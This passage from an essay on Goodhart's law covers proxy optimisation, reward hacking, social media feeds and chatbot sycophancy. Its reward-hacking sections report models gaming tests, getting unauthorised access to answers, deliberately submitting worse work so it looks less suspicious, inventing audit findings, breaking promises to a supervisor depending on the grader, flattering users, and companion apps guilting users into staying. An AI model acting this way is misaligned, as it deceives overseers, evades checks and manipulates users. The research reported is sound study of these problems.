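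A hypothetical care home has 100 staff hours a day to divide between safety checks, which inspectors count, and keeping residents company, which they don't. In this example, the residents' wellbeing is the product of the hours spent on each.

| Hours of checks | Hours of company | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 70 | 30 | 2,100 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |

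If the home starts with 20 hours of checks, optimising the inspectors' proxy raises wellbeing until checks take up half the time, then lowers it. Past 80 hours, the residents are worse off than if nobody had inspected the home. The theorem guarantees that company falls to its minimum, but not that the residents end up worse off. If the law required 30 hours of company, the home would stop at a wellbeing of 2,100, a clear improvement on the initial 1,600. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people lose overall when the omitted attributes can fall far enough and nothing the proxy counts can make up for them.

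The assumption about resources is probably the weakest. In the English emergency departments, shorter waits and survival went together, so a hospital could not have shortened waits by letting more patients die. If a measured attribute depends on an unmeasured one, cutting the unmeasured one lowers the score and the proof fails. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also depends on whether measured and unmeasured tasks compete for effort. A teacher with a bonus moves some hours towards tested skills but has other reasons to keep teaching the rest, whereas the system in the theorem optimises only the score and takes as much as it can from the unmeasured attributes.

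### Why almost every proxy can be gamed

A designer might look for a simpler proxy that is always safe to optimise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) defines a proxy as "unhackable" if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected value of the aim. The paper examines when such proxies exist for a system that follows a policy, meaning a rule for how to act in each situation.

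Suppose a system has three possible policies, and the proxy ranks them in the right order.

| Policy | Aim | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| A or C, on a coin toss | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With only A, B and C available, the proxy is unhackable, because every move to a higher score also raises the aim. Once the system can also toss a coin between A and C, the proxy is hackable, because switching from the coin toss to B raises the proxy from 1.5 to 2 but lowers the aim from 1.5 to 1.

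Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If a system can choose any mixture of actions, the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones, such as a constant, or ones that rank every policy exactly as the aim does. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second result by adding a mild condition on how often the policies visit different situations. It also extends the negative result to systems that plan with an inaccurate model of the world, but finds no comparable positive result for finite sets of policies in that case.

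Language models choose their words with continuously adjustable probabilities, so the discouraging result applies to them. But it concerns only whether a bad trade exists somewhere, not how large the loss would be or whether training would lead to it. In the example above, a system that maximised the proxy would end up at C, which is also the best policy for the aim.

### When to expect a stall and when a reversal

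Researchers use two thresholds for a reversal. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the range in which raising the proxy lowers the true reward. By that standard, the care home is overoptimising once checks exceed 50 hours. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts reward hacking only when the optimised system does worse than the one it started from, which happens after 80 hours. The first standard is more useful for deciding how hard to pursue a target, and the second for deciding whether to have one.

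| What is wrong with the proxy | What happens to the aim as pressure rises |
|---|---|
| Independent errors with thin tails | It keeps rising, but by less than the proxy |
| Independent errors with heavy tails | It rises, then falls back to the starting average, a stall overall |
| Errors largest for middling options | It rises to a ceiling and stalls there |
| It omits things that compete for the same resources | It may rise at first, then falls, and can end below where it started, a reversal |

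El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, similarly distinguish a weak law, under which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, and that harm is more likely when the tail is long. The strong law fits the middle of the second row, where each further step lowers the goal's value, though never below its starting average.

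A reversal lasts only if high scores go together with worse-than-average outcomes, as when the home moves hours from keeping residents company to doing checks. Independent noise, however extreme, does not create this link. So the most useful thing to know about a proxy is probably which resources are used up in raising it.

### Pushing on a reward model

In 2022 researchers measured the whole curve for a language model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one fixed reward model, which they called "gold", as a stand-in for human raters. They trained other reward models on its ratings, optimised a language model against those, and checked what the gold model made of the results. The gold reward rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, in which training makes the behaviour that scored well more frequent, they fitted:

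R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

R is the gain in gold reward, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. (This β is not the strength of the penalty.) The gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), 2.7 times as far out. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and loses all its gains by about 148.

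So the formula allows a reversal in the strict sense, although its exact shape deserves little weight. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. There it had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the rise and fall is better supported than the particular formula. In the same study, correcting for answer length, which a model can easily exploit, did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

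Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that they found no clear law for it. Developers therefore cannot use the 2022 results to work out how many more human ratings they would need to postpone the peak by a given amount.

Kwa and colleagues found thin tails in the reward models they tested, and thin-tailed errors that are independent of usefulness should not produce this fall. They suggest that the errors are related to usefulness, because answers that exploit the reward model tend to have features people dislike. Alternatively, the reward models in the 2022 experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones. I think the first explanation is more likely to fit the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. Gao and colleagues found Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulated curves very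 similar to their own.

### Reward hacking in recent models

Since about 2025, developers have increasingly trained models on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. This removes the reward model's errors, but passing the tests is still only a proxy for solving the problem. A model that finds a way to skip the difficult tests can pass without solving it. This is reward hacking, and it resembles a hospital changing the dates on its waiting list to meet a target.

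*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects several recent cases. When the testing organisation METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run in the same set-up. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model got unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Implausibly good scores gave away the Chicago teachers, but this model's submission would not have shown that sign.

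These are individual incidents, and as with the hospital scandals, nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed. Training experiments show more clearly how the scoring rule produces the behaviour. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Claude model to question other models and find their faults. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings, often by pressing the other model to confess. When they instead hid a specific fault in each model and rewarded the auditor for identifying it, the auditor learned to state conclusions it had not established. Campbell's police officers did much the same when they collected doubtful confessions to raise their clearance rate.

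A third rule, under which a judge compared two investigations of the same model, worked better. The auditor's quality score reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for a much larger model, and it rarely reported faults in models that had none, provided that half its training cases had no hidden fault. The realism of its investigations also rose, from 4.6 to 14.0, although Rosu and Wang did not reward realism separately. Realism was outside the proxy but improved along with it, presumably because realistic questions get more informative answers.

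### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model could learn one trick, such as skipping hard tests, without any general tendency to please graders. Højmark and colleagues studied that general tendency, which they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model represents whatever is grading it and acts on what it expects the grader to reward. In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of text shows a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

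Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to help and a model that wants a good grade act alike whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. Højmark and colleagues therefore separated the two. They wrote thousands of fictional articles and memos in which the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is the difference in behaviour:

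grader gap = rate of A when the grader prefers A − rate of A when the grader prefers B

The other party always prefers the opposite of what the grader prefers. Otherwise, a model that learned that the grader likes A might infer that users like A too.

They applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In tests of harmless coding style choices, the grader gap grew over the run on average across 14 sets of tasks, while the gaps between the other parties changed little. The growth was clear on two of their four main sets, but results were mixed on the other two. They then tested honesty with tasks in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by breaking the promise.

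| Stage of training | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any of the documents. The rate fell to 9 per cent when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task. Good behaviour of this kind depends on what the grader rewards, and a test score cannot reveal that dependence while the grader rewards what the developers want.

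To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most tests, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible but leaves some doubt. A second check is more convincing. In a model that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards, the average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified version. In a weaker reward hacker, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

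The result may not hold for other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking, or at least not at every amount of training, though one null result on a different model does not overturn the o3 findings.

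### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Training can spread a trait that nobody rewards. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and that 60 per cent of the good answers and 40 per cent of the poor ones sound confident. If training raises the share of good answers to 80 per cent, confident answers rise from 50 to 56 per cent of the total, although the grader never looked at tone. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is:

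change in a trait's frequency = covariance of the trait with relative success

In a small simulation, the equation closely matched how an unrewarded trait changed. The trait rose when it was positively correlated with reward and fell when the correlation was negative. A trait that no answer had at the start could not spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking prevail even if it is very rare at first.

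An invented example shows why. Suppose a model doubles the weight it gives a strategy after every ten rewards the strategy earns, and that it initially gives each habit specific to one kind of task 100 times the weight of reward-seeking. After 100 rewards on one kind of task, that task's habit and reward-seeking have both doubled ten times, so the habit still has 100 times the weight. If the 100 rewards are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each habit doubles only once. Reward-seeking helps with all ten kinds, so it doubles ten times and ends up with about five times the weight of any single habit.

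This is awkward for developers, because varied training is also the standard way to stop a model relying on a narrow trick. The argument assumes that reward-seeking earns as much reward as the specific habits do, but a general strategy could easily be slower or make more mistakes on each task. Researchers could test the argument directly by training copies of one model with equal computing power, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, and comparing their grader gaps. If the copies with varied training had no larger gaps, something other than variety would have driven the increase in o3.

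## Feeds and chatbots tuned to clicks and approval

Experiments on models in training show how optimisation changes a model, but not how it affects the people who use it. Social media has the longest record of those effects. For more than a decade, the largest platforms have used software to pick the posts each user is most likely to click on, watch or answer. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that there were 5.24 billion active users in late 2025 and that a typical user spends more than two hours a day on the platforms. Social media is the largest existing case of automated systems optimising a proxy for what people want, and chatbots that learn from people's ratings are a newer one.

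### How a feed ranks posts

Most users would probably say that a feed should show them things they are glad to have seen. Platforms can't observe that, so they use engagement as a proxy, which covers clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. Ranking by engagement works roughly like this:

1. The system gathers posts that the user could see, some from accounts they follow and some from strangers.
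2. A model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to like each post, comment on it, share it or keep watching.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
4. It shows the highest-scoring posts first and records what the user does, and the next version of the model learns from that record.

In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. With only two kinds, the formula would be:

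score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment)

The weights can change which post ranks higher. Suppose a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of commenting on it. For a political rant, the chances are 5 per cent and 4 per cent. If a comment counts for three likes, the photo scores 0.23 and the rant 0.17. If it counts for ten, the photo scores 0.30 and the rant 0.45. An angry comment adds as much to the score as a happy one.

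### Why more use need not mean more benefit

Platforms earn money from attention, but they could harm users even without that incentive. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a platform that cared only about its users' happiness could still go wrong if it judged that happiness by what they did. The paper compares such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

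Their model gives each user two selves. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item, gives up W by not doing something else, and after each item still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self finds an item irresistible with probability p, and then moves on to the next one before the reflective self can object. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. On average, a session has 1/(1 − q) items that the user wants, followed by p/(1 − p) that they don't:

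session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The table works this out for v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Average session (items) | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

The platform sees only the middle column, which keeps improving until the user suddenly leaves. Better content can produce the same numbers. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.9, the average session also has ten items, but the benefit is 10. The platform therefore can't tell from session length alone whether it is helping its users or wasting their time.

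In this model, if moreish items are also somewhat more valuable to users, benefit can rise with engagement at first. If v is 2 + 0.8p, for example, the benefit rises from 5 to 6 as sessions lengthen from five items to six, then falls to zero by about 13.6 items. In both cases, the content that maximises session length leaves the user with no benefit.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users can predict how a visit will go and will stay away if it isn't worth it, so in their model the platform never leaves people worse off than they would be without it. This assumption seems optimistic about how well people know themselves. The model also treats the reflective self's wishes as what the person really wants, which not everyone would accept, since someone who regrets an evening of silly videos may still have needed the rest.

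### Facebook's attempt at a better metric

Facebook's engagement was falling in 2017, and that December the company drew up a plan to rank posts by a new measure called "meaningful social interactions". According to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the measure gave different numbers of points to likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and also depended on how the people involved knew each other. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the change in January 2018. Fortune (2018) quotes him as saying that the goal for product teams would change from "helping you find relevant content" to helping people have more meaningful social interactions.

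This looks like a sincere attempt to bring the proxy closer to the aim. Facebook surveyed users to help set the points, and people cared more about whom they interacted with than about how, according to an internal document described by KEYT, a Californian television station. But staff soon warned that the change was making the platform an angrier place, The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported from internal documents. Company researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage, which did well under the new ranking because it drew comments and reactions. They also blamed the heavy weight given to reshared material, because misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". The company's polling had found that many users put a low value on having their posts reshared.

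The publishers' response is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, and Facebook could not have detected it by testing the new ranking on old posts. The memos are good evidence of what employees with access to the data believed, but much weaker evidence of how much harm the change did, because the published extracts give no effect size and American politics was getting angrier anyway. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports that Facebook defended the change, saying its purpose was to improve people's experience.

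### What people engage with and what they say they want

Milli and colleagues directly measured the gap between what users engage with and what they say they want. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets without knowing which list each came from.

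The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 SD. The difference in anger would move a tweet of average anger in the chronological list to about the 68th percentile. Readers felt angrier (0.27 SD) but also a little happier (0.12 SD), and they felt worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD).

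Twitter's internal experiments had found that its algorithm raised the proxy, time spent on the platform. But when users were asked whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones shown, they rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The comparison may also understate the algorithm's influence, because people choose whom to follow partly based on what it has already shown them. Stated wishes are also a proxy for what benefits users, since someone may say they want less politics and still be better off for having seen some.

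### Paying people to stay away

If feeds make people unhappy, those who leave should feel better. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of this, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. The researchers offered a random 27 per cent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for just the first week, so that both groups went through the process of leaving.

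Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD, but that result was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing 61 outcomes. Averaged over the two platforms and the three questions, the change is equivalent to about four people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". For comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve emotional state by an average of 0.27 SD.

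This effect is small, but so is that of economic growth. If leaving Facebook raised life satisfaction by the same fraction of a standard deviation as it raised mood, the gain would be about 0.12 points on a ten-point scale. At a gradient of 0.4, that equals the gain from 15 years of 2 per cent annual growth. The actual gain may be smaller, since mood and life satisfaction can respond differently, as they did among Swedish lottery winners.

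People who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on phone apps fell by only nine minutes. Those who left Instagram moved all of that time to other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and web browsers, and can't show what would happen if people put their phones down.

Some groups seem to have gained more. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, while Facebook's effect came mainly from people over 35. These comparisons were unplanned, so they are suggestive at best. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people invited completed the study, and volunteers who agree to leave a platform for $25 a week may be the ones who get least from it. Participants also knew that they had left, which could have affected their answers. I think the study is fairly strong evidence that Facebook slightly worsened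 the mood of people like the participants, and weaker evidence that Instagram did the same.

### Changing the ranking

Leaving a platform also means losing touch with friends on it, so studying people who leave doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect. During the same election, researchers working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, switched some consenting users to a chronological feed. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from a George Washington University institute, these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook.

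The feed algorithm clearly raised engagement, but turning it off for up to three months hardly changed people's political attitudes and did not make them measurably less hostile to their opponents. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that companion experiments also found no effect on polarisation when they removed reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources.

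These results are less reassuring than they look. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that a chronological feed still contains posts that other people found through the algorithm and reshared. Switching a few users' feeds also cannot undo any change in what politicians and publishers choose to write.

The results may also depend on whether researchers turn the algorithm on or off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did both on X, formerly Twitter, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. Moving people the other way had little effect. The algorithm also led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would still see after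 switching to a chronological feed (Nature Asia, 2026). The 2020 experiments, which turned the algorithm off for people who had used it for years, could have missed a lasting effect of this kind. But a change in political priorities is not in itself a harm or a benefit, and X's feed did not measurably change hostility between the parties either.

To test whether better rankings could help, Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 election. Each person's feeds used one of five rankings, which favoured constructive posts, reliable news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. Taken together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.03 SD. On a 100-degree scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by an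 average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades.

The new rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, and users reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less divisive feed does not necessarily shrink a company's audience. The extension worked only on computers, so people's phones still showed the usual feed, which probably weakened every effect.

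### When everyone else is on it

People in the deactivation experiments felt slightly better without Facebook, yet they wanted to be paid to give it up. Habit may explain some of this, but Bursztyn and colleagues suggest another reason, that being off a platform gets worse when everyone else is on it. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a value on four weeks of access, with a chance that the researchers would carry out their choices for real money.

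| Average valuation for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted to leave by themselves | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users wanted if others were also being asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for all participants at their university to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same, including students who did not use the platform | $43 | $9 |

The average TikTok user would want to be paid $55 to quit the platform while others stayed, but would pay $24 for everyone to quit together. Among users who wished they could switch the platform off for their whole network, 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok said they used it mainly for fear of missing out. Only 5 per cent of participants said they would prefer a world without Maps, a non-social app included for comparison.

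Some of the answers seem inconsistent. In the money questions, 60 per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram the figures were 46 and 57 per cent respectively. Perhaps a month without TikTok on campus appeals to people who wouldn't want to lose it for good. The Instagram result is also much weaker than the TikTok one, since $6 is close to zero. Students may also depend more on the platforms their peers use than older people do.

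Even so, the study shows how a platform could leave its users worse off than if it didn't exist. This can't happen in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, because the value of doing something else stays fixed. In the study, that value falls as more people join, so a student may sensibly sign up and still wish that nobody had. Income works similarly if people compare themselves with their neighbours.

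The result also weakens attempts to add free services to GDP. Those estimates are based on how much money each person would accept to give up Facebook while everyone else keeps it, the measure in the first row of the table. For TikTok, that method would record a benefit of $55, even though the average user would prefer that everyone on campus left the platform.

### Young people and the World Happiness Report

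Many people blame social media for the fall in life satisfaction among young people in the United States and some other rich countries. Helliwell and colleagues compare the life evaluations of people under 25 in several regions with how many of them used social media.

| Region | Average in 2006–2011 | Change by 2020–2025 | Used social media in the past 30 days (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | 7.54 | −0.81 | 96% |
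| United Kingdom and Ireland | 7.33 | −0.42 | almost 100% |
| Western Europe | 7.31 | −0.31 | 96% |
| Latin America | 6.40 | +0.26 | 90% |

Nearly all young people in these regions use social media, but their satisfaction has risen in some regions and fallen in others. Worldwide, people under 25 have become more satisfied in 85 of 136 countries since 2006–2010. Average hours of use are particularly high in Latin America. This is good evidence that heavy use doesn't always go with falling satisfaction. Social media could still be harmful in Latin America, because satisfaction there might have risen further without it.

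Helliwell and colleagues also use a 2022 survey of 15-year-olds in 47 countries. Girls who spent less than an hour a day on social media were the most satisfied, ahead of heavier users and girls who didn't use it at all. But the correlation between hours of use and life satisfaction was only −0.08 for girls and −0.02 for boys, so hours account for less than 1 per cent of the variation among girls. Life satisfaction was more strongly correlated with a sense of belonging at school, at 0.34 for girls and 0.27 for boys.

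None of these figures establishes a cause. Unhappiness may lead teenagers to use their phones more, and Helliwell and colleagues say they "make no causal claims". The Wellbeing Research Centre's press release, *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), goes further, saying that heavy use "appears to be contributing" to the fall in English-speaking countries and Western Europe. That may be true, but these correlations are poor evidence for it. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from their experimental results in unpredictable directions.

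The type of platform may matter more than the hours spent on it. In a Mexican survey of about 31,000 people, those who used WhatsApp and Facebook more often were more satisfied with their lives, while frequent use of X, Instagram and TikTok was generally associated with worse moods and more mental health problems. Helliwell and colleagues describe WhatsApp and Facebook as platforms for social connection and the other three as platforms for algorithmic content. The two types differed by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations on every measure of well-being. But Facebook also ranks posts by predicted engagement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. Facebook's good result in Mexico is also hard to reconcile with the American experiment, in which people felt better without it.

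The emotional state of Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022, measured on a scale similar to the one in the deactivation study. Leaving Instagram improved the mood of people that age by about 17 per cent of that amount. Allcott and colleagues warn against reading this as the share of the decline that Instagram caused, because spending five extra weeks off the platform while one's friends stay on could have quite different effects from 15 years in which a whole generation joined.

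### Chatbots and the thumbs-up button

Chatbots learn from approval more directly, through reward models that predict which answers people will prefer. Some companies also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give in ordinary conversations. Approval is a reasonable proxy for helpfulness, but people also approve of being told they are right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that agreement with a user's existing views was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. AI researchers call the resulting tendency to flatter and agree "sycophancy".

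On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it praise poor ideas, endorse users' doubts and encourage their anger. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

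The update had scored well in tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt it seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. As with the engagement feeds, the numbers improved because people responded well in the moment. Users noticed the flattery within days because it was crude, and a subtler version might have lasted much longer.

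### Flattery, loneliness and heavy use

Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied milder flattery in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In one experiment, about 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. Those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They were also about 13 per cent more likely to say they would use the chatbot again, so a company that optimised for return visits would favour the more harmful version. The researchers measured what people intended to do after one conversation and did not check whether the quarrels lasted longer.

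*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations about politics with an agreeable chatbot left people with more extreme views and more certain of them, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and thought it was unbiased.

The evidence on loneliness is more mixed. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness in the short term, about as much as talking to another person and more than watching videos. A four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI (Fang and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice, for personal or impersonal conversations. It found no significant differences between the groups in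 loneliness or dependence.

People in that trial who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, depended on it more and spent less time with other people. The researchers did not randomise how much people used it, so the link may exist because lonely people talk to chatbots more. Many headlines still presented it as an effect of chatbots. Every group used the chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether people would have been better off without it.

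Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether people can want a chatbot without benefiting from it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they varied how strongly a model's responses encouraged a relationship with the user, in trials with about 3,500 people. After a month of regular use, people still showed signs of wanting to return, but their psychological and social health had not detectably improved.

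Some companion apps already appeal to the impulsive self. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that when users said goodbye, more than a third of popular apps' replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user was about to miss something. In experiments, these replies produced up to 14 times as much further engagement as a plain farewell. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment did not explain the effect.

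## Ways to keep a measure informative under pressure

Managers who alter the dates on a waiting list and app makers who use guilt to keep people chatting have both found an easier way to improve a number than helping anyone. A safeguard can make such shortcuts harder to use or limit how hard anyone searches for them. Both approaches have drawbacks, and officials in China got round one of the best-documented safeguards within a few years.

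### Auditors who do not depend on their clients

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, highly polluting plants must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, so auditors had good reason to report what their clients wanted. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

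Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed the rules for a random half of 473 plants:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, whatever the readings showed.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without announcing their visits.
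4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. The new rules made such false reports about 80 per cent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better auditors.

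The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. More honest reports seem to have reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

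Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these figures tentative. The size of the fall in pollution also depends partly on a few extreme readings. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that the effect could fade if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

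### Automated monitors in China

Chinese cities used to collect their own air-quality readings and send them to the central government, which did not validate them. Officials could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. From 2012 to 2014 the government connected monitoring stations to a network that transmits readings in real time and raises an alert when those from nearby stations are inconsistent.

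Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, examined 654 air-monitoring stations in 123 Chinese cities. Reported PM10, the concentration of particles up to 10 micrometres across, jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre as soon as a city automated its stations. The average after automation was 99.5, so the earlier reports had left out about a third of the pollution. Satellite readings did not jump, and the stations kept the same PM10 instruments, so under-reporting is by far the most likely explanation. The network was expected to cost over 2 billion yuan, though most of that was for equipment to measure other pollutants.

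Automation prevents officials from changing a reading afterwards, but they can still change the air around the sensor. *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025), a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), reports that 121 official documents from 72 cities mentioned measures aimed at the areas near monitors. Pollution next to the automated monitors fell by 3.2 per cent relative to places farther away. HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) adds that humidity near the monitors rose, which suggests that officials were spraying water there. People living near a monitor may have breathed cleaner air, but the readings overstated the improvement elsewhere.

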